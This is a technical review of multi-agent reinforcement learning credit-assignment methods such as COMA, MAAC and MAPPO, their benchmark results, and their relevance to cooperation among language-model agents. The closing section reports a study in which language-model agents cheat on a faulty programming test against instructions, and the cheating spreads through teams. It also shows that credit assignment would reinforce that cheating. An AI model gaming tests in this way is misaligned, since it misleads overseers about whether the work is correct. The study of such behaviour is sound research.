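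Team size doesn't explain the change well. A counterfactual baseline should help more as more teammates add noise, but COMA was level with MAA2C at four agents, ahead at five and behind at eight. The two benchmarks must also differ in episode length or in how they add up rewards, because one extra agent and landmark can't plausibly make MAA2C's score nine times worse.

Tuning is a more likely cause. In 2020, Papoudakis and colleagues tuned the settings for all the particle tasks on one of them, Speaker-Listener, where one agent tells another which landmark to visit. COMA did badly on that task, scoring −30.4 to MAA2C's −10.7. The chosen settings therefore probably suited MAA2C better than COMA, and switching both to defaults would have removed that advantage. Separate networks alone had raised COMA's 2020 score on Spread from −204 to −169, closing nearly half the gap to MAA2C. However, Papadopoulos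 and colleagues report that other settings made no significant difference to the algorithms' performance in preliminary tests.

Both benchmarks may also favour COMA by scoring the best policy rather than the last one, which helps algorithms whose scores fluctuate. If an algorithm's true ability stays the same but its test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 50 tests will be about 22 points above the average. Papoudakis and colleagues averaged the five runs first and then picked the best of 41 tests, which would add only about 10 points, because a lucky peak in one run rarely coincides with peaks in the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected the best late policy and then averaged over runs. If they selected it separately in each run, as their description suggests, an erratic method gains more from their procedure than from averaging first. COMA's scores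 on Spread varied a lot in 2020. Its average over the whole of training was 41 points below its best, compared with 15 for MAA2C, although slower learning would also widen that gap.

None of these causes has been isolated. Running both algorithms on three, four and five agents with both sets of settings would separate the effect of team size from that of tuning. This would take little compute, since COMA and MAA2C each took about two hours to train on Spread in 2025.

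### From the lead in 2017 to last place

In 2017, COMA had the best results of any learned method. It led central-V, which is essentially the same algorithm as MAA2C, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Three years later, MAA2C did better than COMA on all five SMAC maps, though on three of them neither method won more than 1% of battles.

COMA's early success was partly due to the baselines it was compared with. In 2017, all the learned baselines were on-policy actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues had built for the experiment, so none could benefit from reusing old games. SMAC added QMIX, VDN and IQL, which could reuse them. By 2022, the usual baselines had changed, and *SMACv2* (2022) named MAPPO and QMIX as two state-of-the-art algorithms on the original SMAC.

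Foerster and colleagues also used a different game, the first StarCraft, and let each unit see only as far as it could shoot. SMAC uses StarCraft II and lets units see 1.5 times as far as they can shoot. An agent that sees more can predict more from its own observations, so a centralised critic has less to add. This may partly explain why independent learners, which did badly in 2017, beat COMA on most SMAC maps in 2020. But the maps, opponents and commands also differ, so the scores from the two games can't show how much the wider view mattered.

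Central-V did worse than COMA, but MAA2C, which is nearly the same method as central-V, later did better than COMA. Changes in the game and in the competing methods don't explain this reversal. The training was mostly what changed. The 2020 code ran several copies of the game in parallel, and Papoudakis and colleagues could also tune details such as reward scaling and an exploration bonus. Careful training seems to have helped the simpler critic more than COMA's.

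COMA improved on at least one map after an increase in training steps and a new search for settings. On 3s5z, it won 1% of battles in 2019 and 81% in 2020. How much more it would gain from even longer training is unknown. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a newer combat benchmark, shows how much a ranking can depend on when training stops. All six of its baseline algorithms were still losing to scripted opponents after 40 million steps, and they first won half their games at between 51 and 166 million steps. A version of IPPO with memory finished first, winning 579 of 600 games against the same opponents, and it was still clearly improving at 250 million steps.

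A benchmark can limit training time instead of the number of steps. In the 2025 benchmark, COMA took about an hour on average to train on a foraging task, while QMIX took about eight hours for the same number of steps because learning from stored games requires extra computation. Methods like QMIX and MAAC therefore benefit from a limit on steps, while a time limit favours methods like COMA and MAPPO.

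COMA needs many more interactions when it has to simulate every counterfactual. *Look Back* (2026) tested such a version on a one-step problem with 8, 20 or 60 agents and counted every counterfactual evaluation as an interaction. With $K$ agents, COMA used $1 + 20K$ interactions per round, compared with $1 + K$ for difference rewards and $1 + 3K$ for the paper's own method, RLB. With 60 agents and a limit of 10 million interactions, COMA could play only about 8,300 rounds, RLB about 55,000 and difference rewards about 164,000. RLB did better than COMA at all three team sizes. This result doesn't apply to the original COMA, whose critic estimates all the alternatives in one pass.

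New methods still use COMA's baseline. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a separate counterfactual advantage for each of several goals, so an action can count as good for one goal and bad for another. It estimates each baseline from a sample of alternative actions rather than all of them.

### Outside tests of MAAC

The standard benchmarks don't include MAAC, so readers have to judge it from scattered studies that usually treat it as a baseline for another method.

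*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* tested MAAC and MADDPG on a harder version of Speaker-Listener, with five landmarks instead of three. The speaker sees which landmark is the target but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't know the target. Over 20 training runs, both methods got stuck at about the same level, equivalent to reliably reaching four of the five landmarks. MADDPG had settings tuned for this kind of task, while MAAC kept Iqbal and Sha's original ones.

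The test can't show whether selective attention helps, because each agent has only one teammate, and the softmax always gives a single teammate a weight of 1. The experiment does reveal a limit to MAAC's use of stored experience. MAAC redraws every agent's action from its current policy, but the stored observations still contain messages the speaker sent long ago, when its signals may have meant something else. Replacing these with messages from the speaker's current policy substantially improved both methods, and they reached all five landmarks more often.

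In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) compared MAAC with PPO and with their own method, TAAC, in simulated three-a-side football. TAAC uses COMA's baseline and has attention in both the critic and the actor, so its players share information during the game as well as in training. In the first of four training stages, the players learned to score against a team that didn't move. They then faced one that moved at random, and in the last two stages they played earlier versions of themselves.

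Each method trained for seven days and more than 100,000 games. MAAC learned so slowly that Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora never moved it to the third stage, which meant it never practised against a competent opponent. In the 5,000 matches that followed, it consistently lost to both other methods. Its whole team tended to chase the ball, and the crowded players kept taking it from one another. This gave MAAC a very high count of possession changes between teammates, a measure meant to detect passing.

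Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora suspect that MAAC had too little training or poor settings, and plan to investigate. The comparison was unfavourable to MAAC in other ways. The seven-day limit disadvantaged a method that spends much of its time relearning from stored games. TAAC's players could consult each other during matches, which MAAC's design rules out. Each player had only two teammates and could already see their positions, so the critic had little irrelevant information to filter out. The result is evidence that MAAC with these settings learns football slowly, but the comparison did not test the large teams in which Iqbal and Sha found MAAC's biggest advantage.

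*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) modifies MADDPG so that each agent's critic receives information only about the few agents closest to that agent. This keeps the input short without having to learn attention weights, and it suits tasks where agents mainly affect their neighbours. In Rover-Tower, however, it could discard the one tower a rover depends on, because rovers and towers are paired at random, regardless of distance.

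## What these scores say about cooperation between AI systems

A high score on these benchmarks is evidence of coordination. For example, MAAC's agents did well in Rover-Tower, where each rover has to find a destination that only its tower can see. Agents that train together for a common reward can learn to combine their private observations.

Cooperation between AI systems usually means something broader than what these scores measure. The systems may come from different developers and serve different users, so they may have conflicting goals and no practice at working together.

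### A shared reward removes the conflict

When every agent receives the same reward, no agent can gain at the team's expense. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents can each give up 3 points to give the other 5. If both give, each ends up 2 points ahead. But an agent that counts only its own points does better by keeping its 3, whatever the other does, so two such agents both keep their points and gain nothing.

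If both agents instead receive the total as their reward, each gift raises that reward by 2 points, so the dilemma disappears. The agents still have to learn that giving helps, and credit assignment can help them learn this faster. MAAC also works with individual rewards, but then more accurate credit assignment would only help each agent learn sooner to keep its points.

### COMA's high rank in Coopetition-Gym

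COMA has done well on one mixed-motive benchmark. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) tested 16 learning algorithms on twenty games for two to six agents. "Coopetition" is a business term for firms cooperating and competing at the same time, as Samsung and Sony did in their joint venture to make LCD panels. At each step, every agent decides how much of its resources to put into cooperation. The table gives average returns for each group of five games. For comparison, it includes two simple strategies, cooperating at a random level and tit for tat, which matches the partner's previous level.

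| Games about | COMA | MAPPO | Random | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | 69,613 | 37,480 | 17,595 | 33,066 |
| Trust | 58,567 | 28,990 | 32,418 | 44,762 |
| Collective effort | 804,437 | 89,460 | 56,780 | 610,835 |
| Reciprocity | 126,145 | 62,120 | 42,680 | 110,098 |

Among the learning algorithms, COMA ranked between first and third in every group, while MAPPO ranked between tenth and fourteenth. Their usual order on fully cooperative benchmarks is the reverse. In the trust games, MAPPO did worse than random choice.

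The result doesn't mean that COMA's agents are more willing to cooperate against their own interests. The score is the average return under a reward that already includes part of the partners' payoffs:

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\, \pi_j,$$

where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that agent $i$'s reward gives to agent $j$'s payoff. Some groups of games add terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity. In the game about the LCD venture, Sony's reward gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, and Samsung's gives Sony's a weight of 0.64. With a weight of $D$, giving in the two-agent example changes an agent's reward by $5D - 3$, which is positive whenever $D$ is above 0.6. Agents with Samsung's and Sony's weights would both give, simply because it pays. A high return therefore shows that an algorithm can maximise a partly shared reward.

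The averages also depend heavily on a few games. ISAC, an independent version of soft actor-critic, was the best algorithm in the collective-effort group. It earned about 5.5 million in a game about the Apache web server project, which was 87% of its total, and between 91,000 and 425,000 in each of the other four games. An algorithm's rank in this group therefore mostly reflects how it did in the Apache game.

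MAPPO's low scores look more like a training failure than selfishness. Pant and Yu used the same settings for every game, mostly defaults from the original papers, and MAPPO is sensitive to its settings. IPPO, which uses the same clipped updates, did even worse in the games about mutual dependence, collective effort and reciprocity. The form of the actions may matter too, since COMA, QMIX and VDN all finished in the top half of every group, and all three ran as discrete-action methods even though the games allow any level of cooperation.

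Pant and Yu also trained the algorithms with purely private rewards. In 11 of the 20 games, switching from private to partly shared rewards changed whether centralised or independent training did best. A ranking under one reward is therefore a poor guide to settings where agents' rewards depend more, or less, on each other's results. Pant and Yu tested whether an agent could gain by cooperating less, but they used fixed actions instead of the trained policies, so the results describe the games and don't show whether a partner could exploit COMA's agents.

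### Partners from another team

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Suppose a speaker has five messages and must tell a listener which of five landmarks to visit. There are 5! = 120 ways to match messages to landmarks, and a team can score 100% with any of them, so its score doesn't show how well its agents would work with agents from another team. If the speaker from one team works with the listener from another, they will on average agree about one landmark in five, which is no better than guessing.

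In the main COMA and MAAC experiments, agents played with the teammates they had trained with. COMA's agents share one network, so each agent's teammates are copies of itself that receive different observations.

Two areas of research study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. In zero-shot coordination, agents from separate training runs have to work together the first time they meet, so researchers look for training methods that produce compatible behaviour across runs. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates that may work in quite different ways, and it has to infer what they are doing and adapt.

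In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) describe a small case study in which agents that learned together settled on simple conventions that did not depend on their observations or memory. The conventions failed when the agents' partners did not adapt to them. Tessera and colleagues argue that such conventions explain much of the field's success, but one case study can't establish how common they are.

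In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, entrants trained groups of agents, which the organisers then placed in mixed-motive games with players the agents had never met. The organisers compared the agents' returns with those of the other players. An agent can raise its own return by exploiting others, so the two sets of returns can diverge. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* argues that this comparison supports using other measures of cooperative intelligence alongside the agents' average return.

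### Winning without looking

Even with familiar teammates, some tasks need little coordination during play. *SMACv2* reports a test of the original StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, in which agents trained with MAPPO and QMIX could not observe allies or enemies. Each agent received only its ID number, the current time step and its available actions, so it could do little more than replay a fixed sequence.

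At least one of the two algorithms learned a good policy without observations on all but four SMAC maps. On four of the others (2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane), MAPPO did about as well without observations as with them. The agents still had some information about their surroundings, because an attack is available only when its target is in range. But each map always starts with the same units in the same places, so a fixed sequence of actions usually works.

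In another test, the same researchers hid every feature of the game and trained a network to predict QMIX's team Q-values from the time step alone. The error was below 10% in all but two scenarios.

These results make some of COMA's best scores less informative about cooperation. Its best result in the 2020 benchmark came on 3s5z, and in 2019 three of its four best maps were bane_vs_bane, 2s3z and 1c3s5z. Winning on these maps shows that the agents learned an effective routine, which can be difficult in itself, but not that they respond to one another during a battle.

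Agents without observations failed on every SMACv2 map, where the units and starting positions vary. MACA's lead over MAPPO on SMACv2 is therefore better evidence of adaptable teamwork than a similar lead on SMAC would be. A harder variant of SMACv2 hides each enemy from every agent except the first one to see it, so teammates must infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach modest win rates on this variant, although they came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies.

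Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of check to 37 tasks, using IPPO and MAPPO. Agents with memory did reliably better than agents without it on only 16 of them. To measure how agents influence each other over time, the team estimated

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(\tau^i_{t-1};\, a^j_t \,\big|\, \tau^j_{t-1}\big),$$

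where $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is everything agent $i$ had observed and done before step $t$, and $a^j_t$ is agent $j$'s next action. The mutual information $I$ measures how much agent $i$'s past helps to predict that action once agent $j$'s own past is known. It exceeded the level expected by chance on 30 of the 37 tasks, so some influence between agents is common even where memory brings no benefit.

On StarCraft-style battles, this influence appeared on six of nine maps from the old benchmark and two of three in the style of SMACv2. The SMACv2 redesign may therefore not have made teammates depend on each other more, though three maps are too few to tell. Memory helped on all twelve maps, so information about the battle is useful even though a fixed script can win some battles.

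The particle environments did best, as the only suite in which every task passed all four of the team's tests. They include Spread and Speaker-Listener, which researchers have used to test COMA and MAAC. One of the four tests is hard to interpret, however. It checks whether agent $i$'s private information helps to predict agent $j$'s action when $j$'s own history and current observation are already known. Decentralised agents choose using only their own information, so in an exact calculation $i$'s information should never help. A positive estimate must come from imperfect estimation, such as an incomplete summary of $j$'s history.

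### Credit is not responsibility

When both agents lift the box, COMA gives A an advantage of +5 and B only +2, because B already lifts more often. Yet both took the same action, and the team needed both of them. If B lifted every time, its advantage would fall to zero, and anyone who read that as a measure of contribution would conclude that the team's most reliable member contributed nothing. Both agents also receive zero when neither lifts, even though neither did its part.

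These credits also don't add up to the team's gain, since they total 7 and the team did only 6 points better than its average. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this by adding the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each action contributes. A's lift adds 4 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, while B's adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. The averages are 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B, which add up to 6.

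A still receives three times as much as B for the same action, because each agent's action is compared with what that agent usually does. If it were compared with doing nothing, the Shapley value would give each agent 5 of the 10 points. Neither answer is wrong. COMA's comparison only has to produce useful updates, but someone deciding who was responsible would have to justify their choice of comparison.

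Responsibility also depends on what an agent could have known, but a centralised critic can use information that the agent never had. In the game where two agents each guess the other's random bit, the critic gives a wrong guess negative credit even though the agent had no way of knowing the bit. This does no harm in training, because good and bad luck cancel out over many rounds, but it would be an unfair judgement of a single decision.

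Credit doesn't measure intent either. If a StarCraft unit draws enemy fire and its teammates survive, its credit depends on the estimated effect of the move, so a unit that moved there by accident would receive the same credit.

An agent's score is easier to mistake for a performance review when a language model assigns it. Amato describes LLM-MCA, in which a language model receives a description of the task, a record of each agent's observations and actions, and the team's rewards. It then returns a number for each agent at each step. Training uses these numbers as a learning signal, and the agents later act without them.

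### Teams of language models

Much of this framework also applies to teams of language models. In the version Amato describes, an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, and all the agents share a reward. COMA's critic is harder to apply because it has one output for each possible action, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ different ten-word responses.

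MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic. The team attempts the same task several times, and the average return of those attempts serves as the baseline. Suppose one model writes a program's helper functions and another writes the main part, and four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The baseline is 0.5, so in the simplest version both models get +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. If the helper functions were correct in a failed attempt, the update still makes the first model less likely to write them again. Amato equates the method with the shared-reward policy gradient that Peshkin and colleagues studied in 2000, so MAGRPO relies on averaging over many attempts to separate the agents' contributions.

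Longer conversations make the average harder to use. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which includes MAGRPO as a baseline, points out that once agents have exchanged messages, their prompts can differ between attempts. An excellent reply to a hopeless draft may then get a lower reward than a poor reply to a nearly finished one, and ordinary group-relative training does not account for the difference between the drafts.

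*Stronger-MAS* (2025) addresses this with AT-GRPO, which forms separate groups for each agent and turn. On planning tasks such as path-finding and Sudoku, teams trained this way reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with a single-agent baseline of 14% to 47%. Average gains were smaller on coding (3.87% to 7.62%) and mathematics (9.0% to 17.93%). These results support training models as a team, but they can't show how much the grouping contributed, because the single-agent comparison also changes the number of agents and how they divide the work.

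Other methods change the credit more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes research in which ordinary group-relative training was unstable with several agents and became stable once each agent's advantages were normalised separately. The survey also covers a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, which is necessary in larger teams because even ten agents have about 3.6 million possible orders. Where rerunning a conversation is practical, C3's direct comparisons are another option.

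Training agents together seems to help them cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a main agent delegates parts of a research task to sub-agents that use tools. Training the main agent and sub-agents together did better than training only the main agent, which did better than using a single agent. Another method, MAPoRL, trains models that first answer a question separately and then discuss it. A verifier rewards them for correct answers and for the quality of the discussion, including its persuasiveness. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), the models collaborated better over more turns of discussion because they had trained together.

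These gains do not solve the problem of unfamiliar partners. A model that has adapted to particular teammates may do worse with others, just as the speaker and listener do. The team's structure is also usually fixed. *History Matters* (2026) notes that MAGRPO and a related method, CoLLM, assume a given protocol for which agents take part and how the team combines their outputs. AI systems that meet outside training may first have to agree on such a protocol.

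### When cheating raises the score

A team's score can also rise because its members break the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

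In the main model Vaid tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether they had passed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat (34%) still went on to cheat.

Vaid traced the first cheats to a sentence in the team members' instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of team members cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so teamwork alone didn't cause the first cheats. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team members cheated.

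Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%. Cheating depended on the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In separate tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

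The experiments used released models with fixed weights, so they don't show what training on a shared reward would do. But they show how a return score can hide a failure. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, agents that cheat get a score of 1 while honest agents get 0.

When cheating raises a team's reward, better credit assignment would make the problem worse. Suppose a team passes only if one particular agent cheats, and that agent cheats 7% of the time. With an exact critic, COMA would give cheating an advantage of 1 − 0.07 = +0.93 and honest work an advantage of −0.07. It would correctly identify cheating as the action that raised the reward, and train the agent to cheat more often.
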